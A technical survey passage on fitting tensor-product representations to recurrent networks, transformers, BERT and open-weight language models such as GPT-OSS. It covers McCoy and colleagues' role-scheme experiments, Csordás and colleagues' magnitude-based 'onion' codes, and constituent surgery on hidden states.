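McCoy and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network. A bidirectional network joins a GRU that works from left to right with one that works from right to left. A tree network combines digits, or splits vectors back into digits, along the branches of a tree. They paired every kind of encoder with every kind of decoder. For copying, the best fits were as follows:

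| Encoder | Left-to-right decoder | Bidirectional decoder | Tree decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.99 (bidirectional roles) | 0.40 (bidirectional or neighbours) | 0.88 (tree) |
| Bidirectional | 0.92 (bidirectional roles) | 0.18 (bidirectional roles) | 0.84 (tree) |
| Tree | 0.87 (bidirectional roles) | 0.57 (neighbours) | 0.96 (tree) |

The role scheme that best fits an encoder depends mainly on the decoder. A left-to-right encoder learns tree roles when it is trained with a tree decoder, even though it receives the digits one at a time and does not build a tree, because training adjusts the encoder to produce output the decoder can use.

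No role scheme came close to fitting the network with a bidirectional encoder and a bidirectional decoder. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the network may use roles they did not try, or a code that isn't a TPR. It copied only 83% of lists correctly, so it may also have failed to learn any reliable code, perhaps because each half of its hidden state had just 30 numbers.

The last explanation cannot account for all the poor fits. With a left-to-right encoder and a bidirectional decoder, the network copied 95% of lists correctly, but the best fit reached only 0.40. Order matters in copying, reversal and interleaving, each tested with nine combinations of encoder and decoder. At least one role scheme reached a substitution accuracy of 0.9 in only eight of these 27 cases, and seven of those eight had a left-to-right decoder. The networks were right at least 83% of the time in all 27.

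The 2018 results support a narrower claim than the title *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. The evidence is strong for networks that write their output from left to right and weak for the rest. Some of the failures could be due to the test. A bidirectional decoder first compresses the 60 numbers it receives into 30, so a small error in the fitted vector might be enough to change a digit. Scores could then be low even if the code had the form of a TPR, but nobody has shown that this happened.

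### What the sizes of the vectors reveal

In the main digit experiments, each filler vector and each role vector had 20 dimensions. With only ten digits and six left-to-right or right-to-left roles, the filler vectors could all be linearly independent, and so could the role vectors. The fit can therefore become a lookup table, so its high substitution accuracy does not show that the network reuses its representation of each digit across positions.

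McCoy and colleagues also varied the sizes of the vectors, and those results are more informative on this point. They fitted TPRs to a reversing network, keeping the product of the two sizes at 60:

| Numbers per filler | Numbers per role | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.37 |
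| 20 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.00 |

With three numbers per filler, at most three of the ten digits can have linearly independent vectors, so the fit can no longer be an arbitrary lookup table. The decoder still reversed 82% of lists correctly, which is evidence that the network reuses parts, although McCoy and colleagues present the experiment as a guide to choosing sizes. In 2026 they carried out a more direct test on pairs left out of the fitting.

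In the bottom half of the table, accuracy falls sharply once the role vectors have fewer than six dimensions. Lists of up to six digits have six right-to-left positions, so the reversing network seems to keep these positions linearly independent, as exact unbinding requires.

The same experiments confirm that W is essential. Without it, no combination of sizes exceeded an accuracy of 0.001, even though every combination produced a vector of 60 numbers, the same length as the hidden state. W therefore does more than adjust the vector's length.

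McCoy and colleagues also replaced the tensor product with more compact kinds of binding. Multiplying 60-element filler and role vectors element by element fit the reversing network as well as the full tensor product did (0.99 for both right-to-left and bidirectional roles), with about 4,600 parameters instead of about 24,000. Circular convolution with vectors of the same size reached 0.96 with right-to-left roles but only 0.07 with bidirectional ones. The success of element-by-element multiplication suggests that the network may not need anything as large as a full tensor product to bind digits to their positions.

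### Letters and other architectures

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended these experiments to lists of one to six capital letters and to networks other than recurrent ones. They trained four architectures to copy, reverse and interleave, using 50,000 lists per task:

- a GRU;
- a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which passes its input through a series of layers without recurrence;
- a Transformer, whose encoder produces one vector for each letter;
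- a "bottleneck" Transformer, whose decoder can see only the vector at the first position.

The researchers devised the bottleneck version themselves. In an ordinary Transformer, each vector may need to encode only the letter at its own position, so a fit reveals little about how the network combines several letters. The bottleneck forces the network to encode the whole list in one vector.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task, then fitted TPRs to each network using five role schemes, leaving out tree roles, for a total of 600 TPRs. With bidirectional roles, average substitution accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% for the bottleneck Transformer that reversed lists. The worst of the ten GRUs trained to reverse lists reached 99.98%. Bag-of-words roles did badly on every task except sorting.

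These results make it less likely that TPR structure is a by-product of recurrence, since MLPs and Transformers process their input quite differently from recurrent networks. The later experiments do not include the bidirectional and tree decoders from 2018, so the problem with those decoders remains unresolved.

The bidirectional scheme's advantage does not seem to come from having more roles, and so more parameters, than the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes. The neighbours scheme has 729 roles and still does poorly. Comparing left-to-right with right-to-left roles is a cleaner test, because both have exactly the same number of parameters. They scored 0.06 and 0.99 respectively on digit reversal, a difference that the number of parameters cannot explain.

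### Richer role schemes can imitate poorer ones

A TPR with bidirectional roles can also compute anything a left-to-right TPR can, and the comparison with neighbours does not remove this advantage. Suppose a network uses left-to-right roles, so that the second letter of a list has the same role vector whether the list has three letters or six. A bidirectional TPR has five roles for a second letter, one for each list length from two to six, but the fitting procedure can give all five the same vector.

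The same method works whenever the role in one scheme determines the role in the other. For example, the bidirectional role "second from the left and fourth from the right" includes the left-to-right role "second from the left". Bidirectional roles can therefore reproduce left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles for any network. Neighbour roles cannot reproduce positional roles, because a letter between Q and Z can be anywhere in a list.

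For the sorting network, for example, bidirectional roles had the highest score in the first table, at 0.92, but bag-of-words roles, which record no positions, scored 0.89. The higher score therefore does not show that the network keeps careful track of two positions for every digit.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest removing parts of a successful TPR until removing any more would lower its accuracy. They don't do this themselves, because they want to know whether any TPR fits, and they leave open which one the network uses.

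The published scores already show the effect of merging some roles. Replacing bidirectional roles with left-to-right roles reduces their number from 21 to six. For the copying network, this lowers accuracy from 0.99 to 0.87, so at least some of the extra distinctions matter to the decoder. For the reversing network, merging into six right-to-left roles lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. "Position from the right" is therefore a good name for that network's roles, while "position from both ends" would imply distinctions it hardly needs. Interpreting a network requires checking whether roles can be merged in this way, because their names are a large part of the explanation.

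### How gates can bind digits to positions

None of these networks contains a tensor product, so their bindings must come from other operations. A study of list-repeating GRUs by Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, suggests how this could work. A GRU updates its state by the rule

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

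where u_t is the new content and z_t is a gate, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the new content enters each unit. Starting from a state of zeros, three steps give

h_3 = z_3 ⊙ u_3 + (1 − z_3) ⊙ z_2 ⊙ u_2 + (1 − z_3) ⊙ (1 − z_2) ⊙ z_1 ⊙ u_1

If the gates depend only on position and the new content depends only on the current item, then each term is an item's vector multiplied element by element by a vector for its position. This kind of binding, which takes less computation than a full tensor product, is the one that fitted the reversing network so well.

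In a real GRU both conditions hold only approximately, but Csordás and colleagues found that the gates of their largest network followed the same pattern for every input. Different groups of units shut sharply at different positions. A unit that shuts after the second item keeps that item's contribution and is unaffected by later items. The contribution then doesn't depend on the list's length, so the roles would be left-to-right. If the gates remain partly open, later items weaken the earlier contributions, and the roles also depend on the distance from the end. Gates that shut almost completely would explain the "mildly bidirectional" roles of the copying network.

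### Order stored as magnitude

Small networks learned a different solution. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of six sizes to repeat lists of up to nine items drawn from 30 symbols. During the output phase, each network received the symbol it had just produced as its next input.

They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, a set of directions in the hidden state that holds only one item. To test this, they replaced the contents of some positions' subspaces with those from another list and checked whether the network's output changed accordingly. They then tried the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

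| Numbers in hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the network repeats correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Successful edits, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Successful edits, one subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Successful edits by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
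| Lists a linear probe reads correctly | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

The networks with hidden states of 48 and 64 numbers repeated nearly every list, but neither kind of subspace explained how. Their gates closed gradually and together across all units, so each new item entered the state more weakly than the last. From this, Csordás and colleagues proposed that a symbol has the same direction in every position and that its magnitude encodes its position. They call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

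To test the proposal, they learned one vector E for each symbol and changed the symbol at position j by computing

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E_new − E_old)

Here s_j is a scale for position j, which they built mainly from a term that grows or shrinks exponentially with j. This worked in 87% of cases for the network with 64 numbers. When they fixed the numbers that control how the scale changes with position, the success rate fell to 21%.

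Edits by magnitude also work on the largest networks, even though these have separate subspaces for their positions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the formula can imitate gates that shut sharply because each unit has its own decay rate. As with bidirectional roles, success with a flexible formula does not by itself show which code a network uses. The evidence is better for the small networks, because the alternatives failed.

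### Reading the digits of 3.14

Decimal numbers offer a simple example of such a code. The list 3, 1, 4 can be stored in a single unit as

3 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.01 = 3.14

This is a TPR in which each filler and role is a single number. The fillers are 3, 1 and 4, and the roles are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. One can recover all three digits, and can change the 1 to a 2 by adding 0.1.

However, no linear unbinding returns the second digit. Any linear readout of one number h has the form ah + c. The lists 3, 1, 4 and 2, 1, 4 have the same second digit, so the readout must return the same value for 3.14 and 2.14, which requires a to be 0. It would then return that value for 3.24 too, whose second digit is 2. By Smolensky's measure of crosstalk, the first digit intrudes on the second position with a weight of 1 × 0.1 / 0.1² = 10, while the second intrudes on the first with a weight of 0.1.

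To read the second digit of 3.14, you first find the 3 by rounding down, which is a nonlinear step. Subtracting the 3 leaves 0.14, where the 1 is the leading digit. A GRU can do the equivalent by feeding its output back as input. It outputs the item with the largest magnitude, then uses that item as its next input to remove it from the hidden state, which leaves the next item dominant.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy network that works almost exactly like this, with a vector for each symbol and a single scale that is multiplied by 0.4 at each step. After three items its state is x_1 + 0.4 x_2 + 0.16 x_3. When the output phase begins, the scale resets to −1, so each output symbol cancels its stored copy when it is fed back in. All five versions they trained repeated every test list correctly.

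In the trained GRUs, the scale s_j is a vector with a separate value for each unit, so the comparison with 3.14 is only approximate. If one unit multiplies each successive digit by another factor of 0.1 and a second unit uses 0.5, they store 3, 1, 4 as 3.14 and 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. A third unit with a different factor would make the three roles linearly independent, and a linear readout could recover all the digits. But the GRUs have to store whole symbol vectors, and 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 symbol-position pairs for only 64 units.

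Crowding only partly explains the layered code. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not receive their own output. With 64 numbers in their states, these networks repeated every list correctly, and a linear probe could read 89% of lists from those states. For networks of the same size that did receive their output, the linear probe could read only 1% of lists, and a small nonlinear probe that tried to read all positions at once reached 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 97%. Networks thus seem to adopt the layered code when they have little space and a decoder that can remove symbols one at a time.

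The decoders in McCoy and colleagues' 2018 experiments did not see their own previous output, so the networks could not peel layers this way. The role-size results are consistent with this, because a code like 3.14 needs only one number per role, and the fit to the reversing network failed completely at that size.

### Zhang and McCoy's reply

Zhang and McCoy regard findings like those of Csordás and colleagues as a problem for the linear representation hypothesis but not for TPRs. They fitted TPRs to six networks, with one simple recurrent network, one GRU and one LSTM trained for each of two tasks, copying and reversing lists of six items from a vocabulary of 20. Their decoders did receive previous output. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97%, and the fitted vectors accounted for an average of 94% of the variation in the hidden states (R² = 0.94).

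Linear probes did worse on some of the same networks. For the GRU that reversed lists, a trained probe identified the first item only 58.7% of the time, although the decoder reversed 99.96% of lists correctly when given the fitted TPR. Zhang and McCoy conclude that TPRs can describe codes that linear probes cannot fully decode.

The magnitude edits subtract s_j ⊙ E_old and add s_j ⊙ E_new, which removes one filler-role pair and inserts another, with elementwise multiplication as the binding operation. Csordás and colleagues published their result as a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis, but the formula that succeeded on their small networks is effectively a TPR with the same symbol vectors in every position.

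Zhang and McCoy's experiment, however, tests the small networks only indirectly. Their networks' hidden states have 256 numbers, or 512 for the LSTM, and have to distinguish only 6 × 20 = 120 pairs, so there was enough space for every pair to have an independent vector. Their probes also mostly succeeded, whereas the linear probes on the smallest GRUs recovered almost nothing. A better test would be to fit a TPR to a GRU with a hidden state of 48 or 64 numbers on the original task.

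Some of the probes' errors may also be due to how Zhang and McCoy trained them. For the LSTM that reversed lists, the trained probe identified the first item 65.9% of the time. A second probe, with weights calculated from the fitted TPR, identified it 75.6% of the time. Both probes are linear, so the trained probe had not found the best linear readout.

Even so, the probe is most accurate on the items each network will produce soonest, which suggests that items are stored in layers, with later outputs partly hidden beneath earlier ones. In the reversing GRU, which has to produce the last items first, probe accuracy rises steadily from 58.7% for the first item to 100% for the last two. In the copying GRU, which produces the items in their original order, accuracy is 100% for the first two items and about 95% for the last two.

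### What the form is worth when unbinding fails

Substitution accuracy cannot show whether the parts of a code can be read separately. In the test, the original decoder receives the fitted vector, and a decoder that peels will peel this vector just as it peels the encoder's. A code with independent positions and a code like 3.14 can therefore both score close to 100%.

Fitting a TPR to a layered code is still quite useful. The equation gives the hidden state for any list without running the encoder, and it shows what to add to the state to change one item. It can also be used to decode the list from the state, but only step by step, by identifying the dominant symbol, subtracting its contribution and repeating. The peeling probe of Csordás and colleagues does this with learned symbol vectors and scales. Such a code meets van Gelder's standard of functional compositionality, which requires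 only a reliable process for recovering the parts.

Exact linear unbinding lets a person read the fifth item without knowing the first four, provided the roles are independent and W preserves the necessary information. A later layer of the network can do the same with a few weighted sums. In a layered code, reading the fifth item requires finding and removing the four before it, and a mistake at any step causes errors in the rest. This makes the code less useful for interpretation, because the appeal of a TPR was that one could read what fills a given role directly from the vector.

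Csordás and colleagues note that layered codes suit repeating a list forwards or backwards but cannot serve as a general memory from which a network retrieves items in any order. Copying and reversal are therefore easy tests. A network that answered questions such as "what was the fifth item?" directly from its hidden state would have to keep its positions separately accessible, and a fitted TPR would be more informative about what that network can do with its symbols.

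## Fitting tensor-product codes to sentence encoders and language models

A network has to keep track of order to copy or reverse a list, but order often matters less when processing real sentences. For example, a film review containing "dull" and "tedious" is probably negative whatever order the words come in. Early attempts to find TPRs in networks trained on real sentences had weak results. Stronger results came only in 2026, with large language models.

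### Four sentence encoders

In their 2018 paper, McCoy and colleagues also fitted TPRs to four published networks that turn a sentence into one vector. InferSent and SPINN were trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Skip-thought was trained to predict the sentence before or after a given one, and the Stanford sentiment model to rate film reviews. SPINN and the sentiment model combine words along the branches of a tree, while InferSent and Skip-thought are LSTMs.

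None of these encoders comes with a decoder that reproduces the sentence. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on the encoders' vectors, gave the classifiers the fitted vectors instead, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. On sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks, bag-of-words roles did about as well as any others. Role schemes made more difference on SNLI, where the classifier chooses among three answers and guessing would give an agreement of 0.33:

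| Encoder | Bag-of-words | Tree | Bidirectional | Left-to-right | Right-to-left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SPINN | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Skip-thought | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Tree roles fit the two tree-based encoders best. For InferSent, discarding word order lowers the score by only about six points. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the encoders store a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. They suggest that this results from the training tasks, since other researchers had reached high accuracy on SNLI with a model that ignores word order. The encoders would then resemble the sorting networks, which discarded order when their task did not require it.

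Some of these scores are weak evidence for or against structure. Skip-thought's scores are close to chance under every role scheme, so the fits failed, and bag-of-words matching the other schemes is no evidence that Skip-thought ignores word order. On the paraphrase task, all five fits to the sentiment model agreed with the original at least 98% of the time, but the classifier's accuracy on the original vectors was 0.66 and its F1 was 0.80. A classifier that called every pair a paraphrase would get the same scores if two thirds of the pairs were paraphrases, and almost any vector would then produce high agreement.

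A more sensitive experiment used equations between sentence vectors, such as

(I see now) − (I see) = (you know now) − (you know)

With left-to-right roles, both sides of the equation reduce to "now" in third position. With right-to-left roles, adding "now" changes the role of every other word, so the terms don't cancel. For all four encoders, the equations for bag-of-words roles had the largest errors, between 0.34 and 0.56 times the average distance between vectors. The encoders are therefore sensitive to word order, though McCoy and colleagues describe the encoders' notion of structure as weak. The equations for bidirectional roles had the smallest errors, but they are also the easiest to satisfy, because any equation that holds under bidirectional roles also holds under left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles.

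### BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, applied the method to BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before. BERT places a special marker in front of each text, and researchers often use the marker's state as a summary of the sentence. Jawahar and his co-authors fitted TPRs to this state at each of BERT's 12 layers. They measured only the squared error, with these results at four of the layers:

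| Role scheme | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.0005 | 0.0058 | 0.0428 | 0.0305 |
| Right-to-left | 0.0004 | 0.0060 | 0.0486 | 0.0339 |
| Bidirectional | 0.0025 | 0.0079 | 0.0453 | 0.0334 |
| Tree | 0.0005 | 0.0055 | 0.0363 | 0.0278 |
| Random tree | 0.0005 | 0.0063 | 0.0486 | 0.0340 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.0006 | 0.0066 | 0.0507 | 0.0348 |

Roles from an automatic parser's trees fit best from layer 5 upwards, and Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT implicitly uses a tree-based scheme. The random trees, which serve as a control, also assign many different roles but fit much worse than the parser's trees in the upper layers, so the advantage doesn't come just from having tree-shaped roles.

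In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of research on BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) caution that the differences in error are very small. The bidirectional fits suggest how large a difference should be before it is taken seriously. Bidirectional roles should do at least as well as left-to-right ones, yet their error is higher at every layer, presumably because training did not find the best solution or had too few examples of some roles. At layer 5 their error is 0.0021 higher, which is seven times the margin by which tree roles beat left-to-right roles. At layer 10 it is 0.0025 higher, but tree roles beat left-to-right roles by 0.0065, so the case for trees is stronger there.

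Even a clear difference in squared error would not show whether the extra structure affects what BERT does, because Jawahar and colleagues did not put the fitted vectors back into the network. Some of the structure could also come from the architecture rather than training, since they compared trained and untrained versions of BERT in their probing experiments but not in their TPR fits. Rogers and colleagues report evidence that some of BERT's predictions stay the same when the words of a sentence are shuffled, which suggests that BERT doesn't always need the structure researchers can find in it.

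### The state at the final period

Large language models have no designated sentence vector, so McCoy and colleagues (2026) used the vector at the final period. The models process text from left to right, so the period is the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. The researchers fitted TPRs to the state at this position at five layers in each of seven models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. All seven have public weights, and the versions in the study can each run on a single graphics processor.

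Some texts were lists of three to five nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness". Others were simple sentences of the form "The spy helped the poet". The rest were complex sentences, which varied in structure and could contain passives, relative clauses or two full clauses, as in "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer."

Measuring substitution accuracy requires a decoder, but a language model has no part that turns the period's state back into a sentence. The researchers therefore trained separate six-layer transformers to reproduce the preceding text word for word from this state alone. Given the real states, these decoders reproduced every simple sentence, typically more than 85% of the lists, and typically more than half of the complex sentences. The researchers then fitted the TPRs without using the decoders, and tested whether the decoders could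 also reproduce the text from the fitted vectors.

In the experiments with digits and letters, the decoder was part of the network under study, so a successful substitution showed that the network could use the fitted code. The new decoders show only that another network can extract the words and their order from the period's hidden state after training on up to 200,000 examples. The language model may never use that information. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason they later ran an experiment with GPT-OSS.

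For lists, the decoders were nearly as accurate on codes with bidirectional roles as on the real states. A scheme in which each noun's role is the word before it did substantially worse, despite having 301 roles to the bidirectional scheme's 12. For simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. Neither result shows that the models reuse their representation of a word across positions. The list fits had filler vectors of 300 numbers for 300 nouns, and the simple-sentence fits had 100 numbers for 96 nouns and verbs, so both could have become lookup tables.

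### Linear order and grammar

In sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word and the object always the fifth, so a code that fits grammatical roles also fits positions. On the complex sentences, where the two differ, McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles with syntactic roles, which give a word's grammatical path to the main verb. In the sentence about the runner, the bidirectional role of "runner" is third word from the left and tenth from the right, and its syntactic role is subject of the main verb. Bidirectional roles did substantially better in all seven models.

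This affects what one can say the state represents. If you remove "polite" from the sentence, "runner" is still the subject but becomes the second word. With syntactic roles, "runner" would contribute the same thing to both states, and one could say that the state represents the runner as the one who avoids somebody. With bidirectional roles, its contribution changes. The code records that "runner" is the third of twelve words, and the reader has to work out the grammar from the word order. Adding a word at the end of a sentence also changes the role of every word before it, which makes the code awkward to read.

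The decoder had to write the sentence from left to right, which could have favoured linear order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence, either as nested phrases or as links between words. They gave these decoders the same fitted vectors, and bidirectional roles still did best. It seems that the state at the period mainly stores the sequence and that the decoders learned to parse it.

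Jawahar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in BERT, where tree roles did better than bidirectional ones. The two findings are compatible because BERT processes the whole sentence at once and was trained differently, and the BERT fits were compared by squared error instead of by how well a decoder could use them. The period is also only one token, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that other tokens may carry more of the grammar.

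### Fitted codes that decode better than real states

At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reproduced 71% of complex sentences from the real states and 96% from TPR imitations with bidirectional roles, even though it had trained only on real states. The imitations also gave better results than the real states in other models, often by a large margin.

McCoy and colleagues regard this as support for limitivism, a position Smolensky set out in 1988. Limitivists hold that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. This places them between those who think neural networks make symbols unnecessary and those who, like Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a successful network must implement a symbol system. On the limitivist interpretation, the period's state has the structure of a TPR, but with noise. The decoder learns to rely on that structure and makes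 mistakes where it is noisy. It makes fewer mistakes with the fitted TPR, which has the same structure without the noise.

But the two vectors also come from different information. The language model has to retain the words until the period, and it may lose some. Researchers give the fitted TPR the true words and their positions, so it can supply a word that the model's state lacks. McCoy and colleagues warn that a rich role scheme may contain more than the network's state, and this warning also applies to the words of a particular sentence.

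Both explanations can produce the same scores, so the scores can't show which is right. Suppose the state contains a full-strength trace of the last noun in 70% of sentences and no trace in the rest. The words and positions don't distinguish the two groups, so the fitting procedure gives the noun 70% of its full strength in every sentence. A decoder that picks the noun with the most similar trace would then be right about 70% of the time on the real states and always right on the fitted ones. Now suppose instead that the trace is always at full strength, but other content in the state obscures it in 30% of sentences. The fit averages out the other content, and the decoder gets the same two scores.

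The explanations do predict different results in other experiments:

| Experiment | If the structure is complete but noisy | If the state lacks some of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Train a better decoder on the real states | Accuracy rises towards 96% | Accuracy levels off well below 96% |
| Find the sentence whose fitted code is closest to the real state, without being told the words | This recovers many of the sentences the decoder got wrong | This makes similar mistakes to the decoder |
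| Look at which words the decoder gets wrong | Mistakes depend on how much other content interferes | Mistakes concentrate on words the model had little reason to keep |

The second experiment is the most direct, because it uses the TPR to remove noise from the state without adding the answer. McCoy and colleagues don't report any of the three experiments. If the noise is so strong that no method can recover the word, the two explanations are equivalent for anyone trying to interpret the state.

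An older result shows that a fitted code can outdo the original without an idealised structure. In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues also trained fresh classifiers on the fitted vectors. On whether film reviews were positive or negative, the classifier for SPINN's own vectors scored 0.76 and the one for its bag-of-words fit scored 0.80. That fit contained no word order at all. The likely reason for its success is that it received every word of the review directly, whereas SPINN's vector had lost some of them. (The comparison is imperfect, because a classifier trained on SPINN's own vectors did slightly worse on the fitted ones, at 0.74.)

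The decoder's success with fitted codes shows that the real states have something like this structure on average, since the decoder could not have learned to use it otherwise. It is weaker evidence about individual states. With scores of 71% and 96%, the decoder gave the same output for the real and fitted vectors in at most 75% of cases: 71% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. Substitution accuracy counts only correct outputs, so it does not show how often the two outputs match.

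### Replacing GPT-OSS's input states

McCoy and colleagues avoided the separate decoder in a larger experiment on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs, put sentences into the passive, change their tense, and turn them into questions. It got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks.

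Each prompt began with instructions and at least one worked example. The researchers left the states for this part unchanged because they were the same in every prompt. They replaced the states of all later tokens, at all 25 layers, with vectors from fitted TPRs. GPT-OSS then generated its answer as usual, but without access to the original states of those tokens. Any success therefore shows that GPT-OSS itself can use the fitted code.

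The researchers compared five role schemes. For the sentence "The spy helped the poet", these give the following contents for the state at "helped":

| Role scheme | Contents of the state at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all in the same role |
| Bidirectional, own token only | "helped" as third word |
| Bidirectional, all tokens so far | "The" as first word and two back, "spy" as second word and one back, "helped" as third word and current |
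| Task-specific, own token only | "helped" as verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | "The" as subject's article seen from the verb, "spy" as subject noun seen from the verb, "helped" as verb seen from itself |

The last scheme uses pairs of roles, one for the word being stored and one for the word whose state stores it. At "poet", the role of "spy" becomes "subject noun seen from the object noun". The scheme uses pairs because a word can matter differently to different later words. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" describes the poet and has little to do with the spy, so each noun's state may store it differently.

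The pair roles gave the best results on all six tasks. Average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Storing only the token itself worked less well, which suggests that the states combine information about several tokens. These fits were also much less able to become lookup tables than the list fits, because each role vector had only 50 numbers, while the number of pair roles ranged from 185 in arithmetic to 3,771 in the programming task. Most role vectors therefore had to be linear combinations of others.

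Accuracy again measures correct answers rather than agreement with GPT-OSS, so although GPT-OSS and the version with fitted states both got about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, they may have failed on different ones. The similar scores suggest that the fitted states, unlike the fitted codes for the period, did not correct many of GPT-OSS's mistakes. GPT-OSS may have represented the premises correctly but made its mistakes when drawing the conclusion.

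The arithmetic result also hints at where GPT-OSS calculates. In 7 + −6 × 3, the fitted state at the 3 is a sum of separate terms for the tokens so far. The term for 3 can depend on the operators before it, because the roles include them, but not on whether the earlier digit was a 6 or an 8. The sum therefore has no term for the product, −18. Russin and colleagues found such partial results at the operators in smaller transformers. If GPT-OSS also stores them, it can evidently solve most of these problems without them, perhaps by computing the product as it writes the answer.

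### Human knowledge in the roles

McCoy and colleagues wrote a parsing procedure for each kind of task, which assigns the task-specific roles. In the language tasks, the procedure identifies the subject, the object, and the noun that each adjective or relative clause belongs to. In the programming task, a letter's role can be "second element of the list y, which is the first list to be defined". In arithmetic, a digit's role includes whether it is negative and which operators have come before it, because the order of operations depends on them.

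Much of the analysis that makes these tasks hard is therefore already in the roles before the fitting starts, although GPT-OSS must still work when the resulting vectors replace its own. As with bidirectional roles for lists, high accuracy shows only that the roles contain enough information, not that GPT-OSS makes every distinction in them. Testing for a particular distinction requires comparing role schemes, but differences in the number of roles can confound the comparison. In five of the six tasks, there are more pair roles than bidirectional roles covering all tokens so far, and in the language tasks the pair roles do only slightly better. In the syllogism task, the pair roles do better despite being fewer, at 1,772 against 1,956.

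McCoy and colleagues specified the roles by hand because they wanted to find out how a network represents structure, which is easier when the researcher already has a good idea of what structure is there. In an earlier version of the method, the fitted model learned its own roles, and McCoy and colleagues expect broader kinds of text to require something similar. In its current form, the method is better suited to testing a hypothesis about a network than to finding out what an unfamiliar hidden state contains.

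They describe the result as a single interpretable equation. The names of the fillers and roles are easy to understand, but the matrix W is much harder to interpret. With fillers of 100 numbers, roles of 50 and states of 2,880, W has 100 × 50 × 2,880 = 14.4 million entries, and each task has a separate W for each of 25 layers. Five runs of each role scheme on each task came to 3,750 fitted TPRs, and analyzing this one model took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

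## Editing one filler or role and watching the network's behaviour

GPT-OSS still answered correctly when fitted TPRs replaced its input states, but this does not show that each filler-role pair has the effect its name implies. Suppose Z comes third in exactly the lists where M comes second. A fitted TPR could then put everything about both letters into the vector for "M in second place" and leave the vector for "Z in third place" at zero. The sum would still match the network's state and pass the substitution test, even though the vector for Z contributed nothing. To find out what a vector does, a researcher has to change it alone and watch the output.

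### Subtracting one pair and adding another

A TPR is a sum, so one can exchange a single term. With left-to-right roles,

TPR(Q,M,Z) − TPR(3rd:Z) + TPR(3rd:U) = TPR(Q,M,U)

where TPR(3rd:Z) is the contribution of Z in third position, W vec(f ⊗ r). The terms for Q and M and the constant b are the same on both sides. If a network's own states have this form, the same exchange should work on them:

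target(Q,M,Z) − TPR(3rd:Z) + TPR(3rd:U) ≈ target(Q,M,U)

Here "target" means the state the network itself computes. In this procedure, called constituent surgery, the researcher passes the edited state to the decoder and checks whether a copying network, for example, now writes QMU.

In the running-totals code, the state for "cat dog" is (4, 7, 10, 11). Replacing "cat" with "dog" means subtracting the contribution of "cat" in first position, (1, 1, 3, 3), and adding that of "dog" in the same position, (3, 3, 4, 4). This changes all four numbers and gives (6, 9, 11, 12), the state for "dog dog".

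The fitted TPR does not match a real network's states exactly. Let e be the part of the state for QMZ that the TPR misses. The edited state is TPR(Q,M,U) + e. The substitution test discards e but surgery keeps it, which makes surgery the stricter test in this respect. If e contains a second copy of the Z, and the decoder normally relies on that copy, the substitution test may succeed even though the decoder will still output a Z from the edited state.

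If e is tiny, however, the edited state is almost the same as the network's own state for QMU, so any decoder that can handle that list will handle the edit, even one that recognises each state as a whole. Surgery therefore shows that a researcher can separate and exchange the parts of a state, but it does not show that the decoder reads them one at a time.

### Learning the roles instead of supplying them

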